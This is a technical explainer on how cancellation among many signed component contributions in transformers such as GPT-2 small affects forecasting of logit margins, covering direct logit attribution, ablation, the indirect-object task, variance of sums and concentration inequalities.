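# When cancellation between many small contributions makes model behaviour easy or hard to predict

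## A model's output as a sum of signed parts

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models. For any text, it computes a score for each possible next piece of text, and each score is the sum of positive and negative contributions from thousands of internal parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour from its internal parts, use this sum to find out which parts produced an output. They may also want to use what they know about the parts to predict the total on a new text, or the total after a few parts are removed. The accuracy of these predictions depends largely on how the contributions cancel. Many small independent contributions tend to average out, so their total is steady. When large contributions oppose each other and leave a small total, a modest error about any one of them can be larger than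 the total itself.

### From text to logits

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a common example in this field that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At every token position it keeps a vector of 768 numbers. This vector starts as the embedding, which is the sum of a stored vector for the token and another for its position. Twelve layers then update the vector in turn, each in two stages. The first stage, attention, has twelve heads. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions (it "attends" to the ones with large weights) and copies information from them to the current position. The second stage, the feed-forward network or MLP, handles one position at a time. Each of its 3,072 neurons computes a single number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that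 number, and adds the result to the position's vector.

Neither stage overwrites the vector. Each computes an output from the vector as it stands and adds that output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer it equals

$$x = e + \sum_{l=1}^{12}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{l,h} + m_l\Big),$$

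where $e$ is the embedding, $a_{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ the output of that layer's MLP. The equality is exact. (GPT-2 also adds some constant vectors, which simply count as extra terms.) Code for attention usually hides the inner sum, because it joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and showed that the product is the same as a sum of separate head outputs.

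An MLP splits into neurons in the same way. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, also splits each head into channels, the 64 single numbers that a head carries from one position to another. Together, the neurons and channels give about 46,000 terms on the GPT-2 small architecture. A component is any part that adds its own output to the stream, such as a layer, a head or a neuron. The choice of component affects how much cancellation is visible, since a layer whose neurons contribute +5 and −4 shows only +1 when treated as one component.

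The model normalises the final vector and takes its dot product with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives that token's logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total to give probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. Much of the work on forecasting therefore follows a margin, or logit difference, which is the logit of the correct or predicted token minus the logit of a named competitor. A margin of 3 makes the first token about 20 times as probable as the second, because $e^3 \approx 20$. Margins are also convenient because, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes, any constant that a component adds to every logit cancels out.

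### Direct logit attribution

Since the final vector is a sum, the margin should be one as well. The obstacle is the normalisation. GPT-2's version, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by learned gains $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant $\beta$. All of this is compatible with addition except the division, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector at once. Direct logit attribution takes the value of $\sigma$ that the run produced and treats it as a fixed number. The contribution of component $j$, with output $c_j$, to the margin between tokens $a$ and $b$ is then

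$$C_j = \frac{\gamma \odot (c_j - \bar c_j)}{\sigma}\cdot(u_a - u_b), \qquad \text{margin} = \sum_j C_j + \beta\cdot(u_a-u_b).$$

Here $\bar c_j$ is the mean of the entries of $c_j$, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the stored vectors for the two tokens. The last term is the same on every input.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example of such a breakdown for a single logit. The prompts forbade a particular word. In runs where the model avoided the word, the feed-forward networks contributed +9.7 to the word's logit and attention contributed −1.2. In runs where the model produced the word anyway, the contributions were +12.4 and −0.8.

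For the run that happened, holding $\sigma$ fixed costs nothing: $\sigma$ really did have that value, and the terms add up. The cost comes when someone reads $C_j$ as the amount the margin would lose without component $j$. Taking $c_j$ out of the final vector changes $\sigma$ to some other value $\sigma'$, which rescales every remaining contribution. If $N$ is the whole sum before the division and $n$ the component's share of it, the true change differs from the attribution by

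$$(N-n)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}-\frac{1}{\sigma'}\right).$$

So a component that writes nothing towards either token can still move the margin, purely by making the final vector longer or shorter.

This error can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49% of the average true direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. In a copy of the model fine-tuned with a fixed number in place of each $\sigma$, the gap was zero. The 49% applies to the logit of the correct token. The percentage may well be lower for margins, because the error scales with the total that remains, by the formula above, and a margin is often much smaller than a raw logit.

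### Why the attribution does not describe a changed model

A bigger problem remains after correcting for $\sigma$. Later components compute their outputs from the residual stream, so those outputs depend on what earlier components add. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that the final vector is a plain sum of the layers' outputs, but an edit at one layer changes the outputs of all later layers, so the old sum can't be relied on to predict the new one.

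*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists ways a head's direct contribution can miss its full effect. Apart from the rescaling, a later head can amplify or cancel what the first head wrote, and the cancellation can be strong enough that the direct score has the wrong sign. A later MLP can also turn an output with no useful direct effect into one that favours the answer, in which case the direct score misses the head altogether. The attribution is best read as a record of what each component wrote in one run, and it does little to explain why.

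### Ablation and activation patching

To learn what a changed model does, researchers change it and run it again. Ablation replaces a component's output with something that carries no information about the current input $x$. The three common kinds differ in the replacement, and each makes a different immediate change to the component's own term in the sum (still holding $\sigma$ fixed):

| Kind | Replacement | Immediate change to the term |
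|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zero | $-C_j(x)$ |
| Mean ablation | the component's average output over a reference set of texts | $\text{average of } C_j - C_j(x)$ |
| Resample ablation | its output on another text $x'$, drawn at random | $C_j(x') - C_j(x)$ |

A head that adds +2 to the margin on every text looks important under zero ablation, but mean ablation of the same head changes nothing. Both results are correct, so a forecast of an ablation's effect has to specify the kind of ablation.

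The choice of replacement value matters in GPT-2. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the damage from ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information the component carried, and spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later components misleading information or puts them in a state that never came up in training. For each component, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm on a single task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, this constant did 11% of the damage of zero ablation, 18% of the damage of resampling and 33% of the damage of mean ablation, so most of the damage measured by the standard methods was spoofing. The choice can matter less in other models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 between the effects of zero and mean ablation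 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often not close to zero.

Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter picks two matched prompts, saves a component's activation on the first, and inserts it during a run on the second. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so patching from one to the other tests only for components that handle the landmark's identity.

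Putting an activation from the altered prompt into the original run ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary, and the reverse ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can do a job alone, noising one has no effect because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. If the job needs both heads, noising either one disrupts the behaviour, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

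### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on cancellation comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is the indirect object, "Mary", so the margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

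Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Four groups matter most here.

- **Name movers** attend to the right name and raise its logit. There are three: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counting from zero.
- **Negative name movers**, heads 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes, which training punishes heavily.
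- **Backup name movers** are eight heads that contribute little in a normal run and take over when the name movers are gone.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They act mainly through the name movers, so their direct contributions understate them badly: when Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from sentences where the two people had swapped roles, the average margin went from 3.55 to −3.16.

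### Two different forecasts

A person who has the attribution for a batch of IOI sentences could try to forecast two things, and they call for different knowledge.

One quantity to predict is the margin on new inputs to the same model. The formula for the sum holds on every input, so the only uncertainty is how the contributions vary from text to text and whether they vary together. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the right name. For example, they put "Mary had a good day" between John and Mary's trip to the store and John's gift. The average margin fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Inserting a sentence that repeated the other name instead left the margin at 3.64, so the extra length did not cause the drop.

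The other forecast is the margin after somebody has changed the model. Subtracting the contributions of the removed components fails to predict this margin for the name movers. These three heads are the largest direct contributors in favour of the right name, yet the margin dropped by only 5% when Wang and colleagues ablated all of them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, also found that removing the three heads changed a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. The backup heads make up most of the loss, which the literature calls self-repair. Measuring each removal separately is better than subtracting attributions, but it may not be enough either. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of patching several components together contains interaction terms that no single-component experiment can detect.

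### The same total from two different lists

Even if the rest of the model does not react in this way, two equal totals can differ greatly in how easily they change. For example, two hypothetical prompts might each have ten contributions that sum to a margin of 3 logits.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 8, 6, 5, 3, 2, −1, −3, −4, −6, −7 |
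| Sum of positive terms | 3 | 24 |
| Sum of negative terms | 0 | −21 |
| Margin | 3 | 3 |
| Margin if the largest term shrinks by 10% | 2.94 | 2.2 |
| Odds for the favoured token after that | 19 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

Prompt B's negative terms add up to seven times the margin, the same as the median ratio Oskin found for single logits across eighteen models when counting individual neurons and attention channels.

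In prompt A no term can be larger than the total, so a 10% change in one term can never move the margin by more than 10%, and a 10% change in the largest term moves it by 2%. Prompt B has no such limit, and a 10% cut in its largest term removes 27% of the margin. Even a 10% change in its smallest term, −1, shifts the margin more than a 10% change in prompt A's largest term. The absolute sizes of the terms in prompt B add up to 45, which is 15 times the margin. This ratio is called the cancellation factor, and for prompt A it is 1. Deleting the largest term and keeping the other nine unchanged would leave a margin of 2.4 in prompt A and −5 in prompt B, where the other token would then score higher.

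## How signs and correlations set the uncertainty of a total

For a single prompt in a single trained model, every contribution is a fixed number and a second run gives the same list. We therefore can't say how often prompt B's largest term would shrink by 10%, or whether the other nine terms would change at the same time. Those are questions about probability, and a claim such as "the margin will be between 1 and 5 with 95% probability" means nothing until the forecaster says what could have turned out differently.

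### What is random

The prompt is usually the random element. The forecaster specifies a collection of texts, such as the indirect-object sentences of Wang and colleagues, and imagines drawing one at random. A 95% probability then means that the prediction holds for 95% of the texts in that collection. The figure may not hold for another collection, even one whose texts differ only by an inserted sentence.

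The randomness can also lie in the weights, because training starts from random ones. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem of this kind about a one-layer network whose input weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution. Its inputs are long lists of yes-or-no features, only a few of which are "yes" at once. If the number of neurons is at least of the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ (ignoring logarithmic factors), then for every pair of features some weighted sum of the neurons gives the logical AND of the pair to within $\varepsilon$. The probability of drawing weights for which this fails is negligible. Training adjusts all the weights together towards one objective, so there is no reason to expect them to stay independent, and the theorem doesn't automatically apply to a trained model.

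Finally, the forecaster may know each contribution only approximately and treat the errors as random. Numerical analysts do this with rounding errors, even though those too are fixed once the computation is fixed. The traditional worst-case bound for $n$ rounding errors grows in proportion to $n$. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, model the errors as independent with mean zero and get a bound that grows like $\sqrt n$. In a related approach, *Probabilistic Error Analysis* writes the total error as a sum of local errors and applies a concentration inequality, which bounds the probability that a random sum lies far from its mean. The same method works for errors in estimated contributions, provided there is some reason to think the errors are independent.

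### The variance of a sum

The arithmetic is the same for all three sources. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the contributions, $\mu_j$ the average of $X_j$, and $S$ the total. The total's deviation from its own average is the sum of the deviations $X_j-\mu_j$. Squaring that sum gives $n$ squares and $n(n-1)$ cross products, and averaging them gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(X_j)+\sum_{j\neq k}\operatorname{Cov}(X_j,X_k).$$

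The covariance of two contributions is positive if they tend to be above their averages on the same prompts, and negative if one tends to be above its average when the other is below. Dividing the covariance by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The formula does not depend on the averages $\mu_j$. A head that contributes −2 on every prompt therefore adds no uncertainty, and the sign of a contribution matters only through how it varies with the others.

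If every contribution has standard deviation $s$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the formula becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=n s^2\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Suppose each head's contribution to the margin has a standard deviation of 0.1 logit across prompts, everything else in the model contributes a constant, and the margin averages 3 logits. The last column below uses a normal (bell curve) approximation for the total.

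| Correlation between heads | Standard deviation of the margin | Prompts on which the wrong token wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.69 | 26% |
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.6% |
| −0.005 | 0.64 | about 1 in 700,000 |
| −1/143 | 0 | none |

The figure of 1 in 700,000 shouldn't be taken literally, because a normal approximation is unreliable that far from the average. The rest of the table is more robust, and the differences are large for such small correlations. At a correlation of 0.1, one head accounts for only 1% of the variance of another, and few people would notice the relationship in a scatter plot. But the variance of the total includes 144 variances, which add up to 1.44, and 20,592 covariances, which add up to 20.6.

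Small negative correlations matter just as much. A variance can't be negative, so the common correlation can't fall below $-1/(n-1)$, which for 144 heads is about −0.007. At that value, variations in the heads' contributions cancel exactly and the total is constant. Correlations this small are very hard to estimate one pair at a time, because with 1,000 prompts the standard error of a single correlation is about 0.03. It is much easier to measure the variance of the total and divide it by the sum of the separate variances. The ratio is 1 for uncorrelated heads, 15.3 at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.285 at −0.005.

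### The effective number of independent terms

Positive correlations often come from a shared cause. For example, some prompts may point to the right name more clearly than others, and many heads may respond to that. A simple model of this is

$$X_j=\mu_j+s\left(\sqrt r\,Z+\sqrt{1-r}\,E_j\right),$$

where $Z$ is a property of the prompt that affects every head and $E_j$ is variation peculiar to head $j$, all with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding heads together averages out the $E_j$ but leaves $Z$ untouched. To see how much averaging is left, one can ask how many independent heads would give an average as steady as the average of these $n$. The answer is the effective number of independent terms,

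$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

At a correlation of 0.1, 144 heads are equivalent to 9.4 independent ones, and no number of heads is equivalent to more than $1/r=10$. A model with more heads but the same correlation would therefore be hardly any easier to forecast. If each added head had the same average contribution and spread, the share of prompts with the wrong sign would fall from 26.1% to no lower than 25.5%, whereas it would approach zero if the heads were independent.

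Neuroscientists face a similar problem. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* explains that single neurons often detect a weak stimulus about as well as the whole animal does. This is puzzling because combining many noisy neurons should give better detection, and correlated noise is one proposed explanation. *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* estimated the size of the effect in an experiment that used laser light to raise firing rates and lower correlations between neurons. In one condition, the calculated limit on the signal-to-noise ratio of a large pool rose by 20.1%, compared with 10.6% when the calculation ignored the change in correlations.

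A shared cause can make the total more certain when it acts on contributions of opposite sign. Suppose that 72 heads push the margin up, 72 push it down, and some property of the prompt strengthens both groups. Two heads in the same group have a correlation of 0.5, and two heads in different groups have a correlation of −0.5. These strong correlations nearly cancel, averaging about −0.0035 over all pairs. The standard deviation of the margin is 0.85, lower than if the heads were independent.

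That steadiness depends on both groups being present. If someone removes the 72 negative heads and the others don't change, the standard deviation rises from 0.85 to 5.13. A forecaster who had seen only the intact model, or only the average correlation, would have had no reason to expect this increase. Independent heads are much safer to remove, since removing half of them lowers the standard deviation from 1.20 to 0.85.

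### How cancellation magnifies error

The variance formula describes how far a total moves in logits. Whether that is a lot depends on the size of the total, so the cancellation factor is useful again here. For contributions $C_1,\dots,C_n$, its formula is

$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_j |C_j|}{\left|\sum_j C_j\right|}.$$

The numerator is the gross contribution and the denominator is the size of the net. Suppose that a forecaster's estimate of each contribution is off by a fraction $\delta_j$ of its true value, and that no $\delta_j$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The error in the net is $\sum_j\delta_jC_j$, which is at most $\varepsilon\sum_j|C_j|$. Dividing by the net gives

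$$\text{relative error of the net}\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\kappa.$$

The error reaches the bound in the worst case, when the forecaster overestimates the size of every positive contribution and underestimates the size of every negative one. In *Accurate Sum and Dot Product*, Ogita, Rump and Oishi (2005) derive the same quantity for sums of floating-point numbers and call it the condition number of the sum.

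For positive contributions of 8 and negative contributions of −7, the net is 1 and the cancellation factor is 15, as for prompt B. The effect of a 5% error depends heavily on which contributions share it:

| Errors in the contributions | Error in the net |
|---|---|
| Every contribution 5% too large | 5% |
| Positive contributions 5% too large, negative ones correct | 40% |
| Positive contributions 5% too large, negative ones 5% too small | 75% |
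| Independent errors with a standard deviation of 5%, over 1,000 contributions of equal size | about 2.4% |

The first row shows the effect of misjudging the final normalisation, which rescales every contribution by the same factor. The 40% in the second row is 5% of 8, or 0.4, divided by the net of 1. In the last row each contribution has size 0.015, so its error has a standard deviation of 0.00075. The standard deviation of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so for the total it is 0.00075 times $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.024.

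In general, independent errors of relative size $\varepsilon$ in $n$ equal contributions give a relative error of $\varepsilon\kappa/\sqrt n$ in the total. Many contributions can therefore compensate for a high cancellation factor, but only if the errors are independent. They may well not be, because a method that overstates one active neuron's effect will probably overstate the effects of similar neurons too. The forecast then moves from the last row of the table towards the second.

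When the contributions are unequal, the error in logits has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j C_j^2}$. If each of the ten contributions has an independent 10% error, the standard deviation for the margin of 3 is 0.11 on prompt A and 1.58 on prompt B. The forecaster would get the margin's sign wrong about 3% of the time on prompt B and almost never on prompt A.

Rounding error is a useful check on these formulas. Suppose a computer adds about 46,000 neuron and channel contributions in single precision, where each operation has a relative error of at most $6\times10^{-8}$, and the cancellation factor is 15. The worst-case bound of Ogita and colleagues allows an error of about 4% in the total. If the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, as Higham and Mary assume, the error is of the order of 0.02%.

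The cancellation factor grows without limit as the net approaches zero, so it is a poor summary for prompts on which the two tokens are almost tied, and an error in logits is more informative. The factor measures sensitivity to *relative* errors. If every estimate is off by an independent 0.01 logit, regardless of the contribution's size, the uncertainty in logits is the same with or without cancellation.

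### Three inequalities and their conditions

Three classical inequalities bound the probability of a large forecast error, which a standard deviation alone does not determine. They differ in what the forecaster has to know.

**Chebyshev's inequality** needs only the mean and variance of the total:

$$P\bigl(|S-E[S]|\ge t\bigr)\le \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{t^2}.$$

The contributions can depend on each other in any way, because the variance of the total already includes every covariance. However, allowing any kind of dependence makes the bound weak.

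**Hoeffding's inequality** needs independent contributions that stay within known limits. Wassily Hoeffding published it in 1963, in a paper reprinted as *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1994). If $|X_j|\le c_j$ for every $j$, then

$$P\bigl(|S-E[S]|\ge t\bigr)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\sum_j c_j^2}\right).$$

Hallman (2020) points out in *Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* that this holds for every $n$, not only in the limit of many terms. It therefore gives a guarantee that a normal approximation doesn't.

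**Bernstein's inequality** also requires independence and limits, but makes use of the variances. If no contribution is ever further than $b$ from its own mean, and $V$ is the sum of the variances, then

$$P\bigl(|S-E[S]|\ge t\bigr)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2(V+bt/3)}\right).$$

This helps when contributions are usually much smaller than their limits. The table applies each method to 144 contributions with mean zero, and gives the distance from zero that the total exceeds at most 5% of the time. In the first case, each contribution is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. In the second, each contribution still has a limit of 0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.03.

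| Method | Contributions of ±0.1 | Usually smaller contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Chebyshev | 5.37 | 1.61 |
| Hoeffding | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Bernstein | 3.38 | 1.11 |
| Normal approximation | 2.35 | 0.71 |

The worst case is the sum of 144 contributions of size 0.1, all with the same sign. A bound that assumes such agreement can be too loose to be useful. Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, notes that in a model of memory, the worst-case bound on interference from other stored patterns can exceed the signal, although random signs keep the actual interference far smaller.

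For the ±0.1 contributions, the exact answer is 2.4, so the normal approximation is very good and Hoeffding's bound is about a third too large. Some of that excess is avoidable. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added missing factors to two of them.

The gaps are wider for rare events. With an average margin of 3 and independent variations of ±0.1, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the wrong token wins on at most 16% of prompts, and the one-sided Hoeffding inequality guarantees at most 4.4%. The normal approximation gives an estimate of 0.6%, which is not a guaranteed upper limit.

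### What survives when the contributions depend on each other

Hoeffding's inequality requires full independence, not just zero correlation between every pair. Janson (2002), in *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables*, mentions an example with three independent random signs $\xi_1,\xi_2,\xi_3$, each +1 or −1. Any two of the products $\xi_1\xi_2$, $\xi_1\xi_3$ and $\xi_2\xi_3$ are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

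The same construction with 17 signs gives 136 products. If each product contributes ±0.1 to a margin, every correlation is zero and the total's standard deviation is 1.17, just as for independent contributions. But the total depends only on how unevenly the 17 signs split between plus and minus, and it exceeds its mean by 5.2 or more about 1.3% of the time. For independent contributions, Hoeffding's bound on that probability is about 1 in 21,000. Chebyshev's bound of 5% still holds, so a forecaster who has measured only correlations can use Chebyshev's inequality but not the two stronger inequalities.

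There are two important kinds of dependence under which a version of the stronger bounds survives. The first is negative association, which Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983), in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, define as follows. Take any two separate groups of the variables, $A$ and $B$, and any functions $f$ and $g$ that never decrease when one of their inputs increases. Then

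$$\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(f(X_i,\,i\in A),\;g(X_j,\,j\in B)\bigr)\le 0.$$

Roughly, when one group is high, any separate group tends to be low. The standard example is the number of balls in each bin after someone throws a fixed number of balls into the bins at random. If some bins have many balls, fewer are left for the rest. *Balls and Bins* (Dubhashi and Ranjan, 1996) studies this example in detail.

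Dubhashi and Ranjan show that Hoeffding's bound applies unchanged to negatively associated variables. The original proof uses the average of $e^{uS}$ for a positive number $u$. This average equals the product of the separate averages of $e^{uX_j}$ when the variables are independent, and is at most that product when they are negatively associated, so the rest of the proof is unchanged. Zhang (2020), in *Some deviation inequalities for sums of negatively associated random variables*, cites a more general theorem by Qi-Man Shao. It states that the average of any non-decreasing convex function of a negatively associated sum is no larger than it would be if the variables were independent with the same individual distributions. Bernstein's inequality therefore also holds for negatively associated variables.

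Negative association does not tighten these bounds, however. For 144 negatively associated contributions of ±0.1 with pairwise correlations of −0.005, the standard deviation of the total is 0.64, but Hoeffding's 95% bound is still 3.26. Chebyshev's inequality with the measured variance gives 2.86, so it is the better choice here, although it is usually weaker.

Negative association is also a demanding condition. Joag-Dev and Proschan show that jointly normal variables are negatively associated if every correlation between them is zero or negative. The two opposed groups of 72 heads do not meet this condition, because heads in the same group have a correlation of 0.5.

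Competition between two parts makes their total steadier only if both push it in the same direction. Dubhashi and Ranjan note that negative association survives when one applies functions to separate groups of variables, provided the functions are all non-decreasing or all non-increasing. Reversing the sign of only some variables can destroy it. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", with weights $p$ and $1-p$. If attention to either name raises a score at the same rate, the total is constant. But if the head copies whichever name it attends to, attention to "Mary" raises the margin and attention to "John" lowers it. The two contributions then rise and fall together, and the variance of their sum is twice what it would be if they were independent.

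The second kind is partial dependence, where many of the contributions are independent of each other but some are not. Janson's method sorts the contributions into groups so that those *within* each group are independent. If $\chi$ is the smallest number of groups that works, Hoeffding's bound holds with the exponent divided by $\chi$, and the 95% distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt\chi$. (Janson's own version uses a slightly smaller number, $\chi^*$, which allows a contribution to be split between groups.)

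For the 144 heads, the bound depends on the pattern of dependence:

- If the heads form 72 pairs, and only the two heads in a pair depend on each other, then two groups are enough, with one head from each pair in each group. The distance is 4.61.
- If the twelve heads in a layer depend on each other in some unknown way, but different layers are independent, then twelve groups are needed, with one head from each layer in each group. The distance is 11.3.
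- If every head depends on every other, each head needs its own group. The formula gives 39.1, which is worse than the 14.4 from assuming that all the signs agree.

The last result holds even when the dependence is very weak. With a correlation of 0.001 between every pair, the true standard deviation is only 7% higher than for independent heads, but the bound is useless. Janson remarks that the method ignores the strength of the dependence and is likely to be wasteful when it is weak. This is a serious limitation for language models, because the heads all read from the same residual stream and it seems unlikely that any two are exactly independent. In practice, a measured variance will often be more useful than a theorem that assumes independence.

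### Why a few large contributions spoil the averaging

So far the heads have all been about equally variable. Suppose instead that 143 heads contribute independent variations of ±0.1, and the remaining head contributes nothing on 98% of prompts and −5 on the other 2%. The average margin is still 3. The standard deviation rises only slightly, from 1.20 to 1.39, and a normal approximation predicts that the margin will have the wrong sign on 1.5% of prompts.

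The true error rate is about 2.4%. The wrong token wins 0.5% of the time on prompts where the unusual head is inactive and 94% of the time where it is active. About 80% of errors fall on the 2% of prompts where the head is active, and a random sample of 100 prompts has a 13% chance of containing none of these. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities account for the head if the forecaster knows its limits. Hoeffding's 95% distance then rises from 3.26 to 7.5, and Bernstein's from 3.38 to 13.1.

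A forecaster who can tell when the head will be active can predict most of the errors. Knowing more about the other 143 heads would help very little, so the effort should go into that one. Averages over many components can make such a head hard to find. *How to read neuron-dropping curves?*, a paper on brain recordings, describes a population of 50 neurons, only one of which carries any information. Decoding accuracy, averaged over random selections of neurons, still rises smoothly with the number selected, because a larger selection is more likely to include the informative neuron. The paper recommends also ranking the neurons and plotting their individual contributions.

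A forecaster has to ask whether the contributions are thin (many small ones) or concentrated (a few large ones), and how they vary together. The table below combines these two questions.

| | Independent variation | Shared variation in the same direction | Compensating variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thin** | Averages and variances are enough for a good forecast on new prompts. Removing a few components changes little if the rest do not react. | The average alone is a poor forecast, however many components there are. The forecaster has to measure the shared cause on each prompt. | The total is steadier than its parts suggest, and its measured variance gives the forecast. Removing one side can make it far more variable. |
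| **Concentrated** | The forecaster needs the few large contributions on each prompt and can use averages for the rest. | One large contribution may reveal the others, so a single good measurement can go a long way. Without it, large misses are common. | The forecast is good while the large contributions continue to offset each other. Removing one can shift the total by more than its original size. |

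## Measuring how much cancels in a trained model

The examples so far used invented contributions and correlations. In a real model, a single run is enough to compute every contribution, and their signs and sizes show how much cancels on that prompt. Measuring how the contributions vary together takes many runs.

### A procedure for one prediction

1. Fix the prompt, the token position and the quantity to explain, preferably a margin over a named competitor.
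2. Choose the unit: layer, head, neuron or channel.
3. Compute each unit's signed contribution by direct logit attribution.
4. Check that the contributions, together with the embedding and any constants, add up to the model's own output.
5. Report the sum of the positive contributions $P$, the opposing mass $M$, the net $N=P-M$ and the gross $P+M$, along with how many units make up most of each side.

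For a positive net, the cancellation factor follows from the ratio of opposing mass to net:

$$\kappa=\frac{P+M}{P-M}=1+\frac{2M}{N}.$$

An opposing mass of twenty times the net, for example, gives a factor of 41.

The fourth step catches many programming errors. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for reward models, which score whole responses instead of predicting tokens. Its tests require the contributions plus a constant to match the model's score to floating-point precision. *Semantic Gravity Wells* ran a similar check in 32-bit arithmetic, although its main experiments used bfloat16, a 16-bit format. In bfloat16, next-token probabilities for the same prompt differed between batches by a median of 0.003 and by as much as 0.18.

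Bfloat16 rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%, so with a cancellation factor of 41, rounding every contribution once could shift the net by up to 16%. The total can also be correct when individual terms are wrong. For example, if the code swaps the labels of two heads, the sum stays the same.

### Fifty-three components or twenty-four thousand

Oskin made the most detailed measurements of this kind, mainly on a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained for the purpose. It has 46,080 components, made up of 36,864 neurons and 9,216 attention channels. The measurements cover 115 predictions, each the model's first choice with a probability of at least 0.3. The quantity to explain is the predicted token's logit rather than a margin, and the net total excludes the part that comes directly from the embedding.

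A natural way to measure how widely a prediction is spread across components is to rank them by contribution and count how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. The count depends heavily on which total one uses. The table gives the three counts for the two hypothetical prompts from earlier, which have ten contributions each, and the median counts for the real model.

| Components needed to reach 90% of | Prompt A | Prompt B | Oskin's model |
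|---|---|---|---|
| the net | 8 | 1 | 53 |
| the positive contributions | 8 | 4 | 11,974 |
| the gross (ranked by absolute size) | 8 | 8 | 23,971 |

On prompt A nothing cancels, so the three counts agree. On prompt B the largest contribution is bigger than the margin, so the net count is 1. The net count therefore makes prompt B look simpler than prompt A, although prompt B's margin is much harder to predict.

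In Oskin's model, the median opposing mass is twenty times the net, compared with seven times across all eighteen models in the study. (The abstract compares the opposing mass with "the mass carrying" the prediction, but the body of the paper defines the ratio by the net. The phrase can't mean the positive contributions, because the net would then be negative.) The choice of a 90% threshold matters much less than the choice of total. In five of the models, raising the threshold to 99% increased the net count by only 16% to 25%.

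The count also depends on the unit. Counting whole heads instead of channels reduced the number of components from 53 to 24 and raised attention's share of them from 27% to 45%, so counts from studies that use different units aren't comparable.

These figures also don't carry over to margins between tokens. In six of the models, Oskin also measured the net contribution to a token that narrowly lost. It was 63% to 84% of the winner's, so the difference between the two was only 16% to 37% of the winner's net contribution. This makes the denominator of the cancellation factor smaller, but the gross contribution may shrink too, because a component that raises both tokens equally adds nothing to the difference. A forecaster interested in a margin has to compute the contributions to it separately.

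### Removing components, or keeping only a few

Oskin prefers the net count because it picks out components that the prediction depends on. To test this, Oskin removed components one after another, starting from the top of the ranking, until the prediction changed. This changed 73% of predictions, after a median of 13 removals. The rest stayed the same even after Oskin removed the whole set that accounts for 90% of the net. Removing equal numbers of random components changed at most 5% of predictions.

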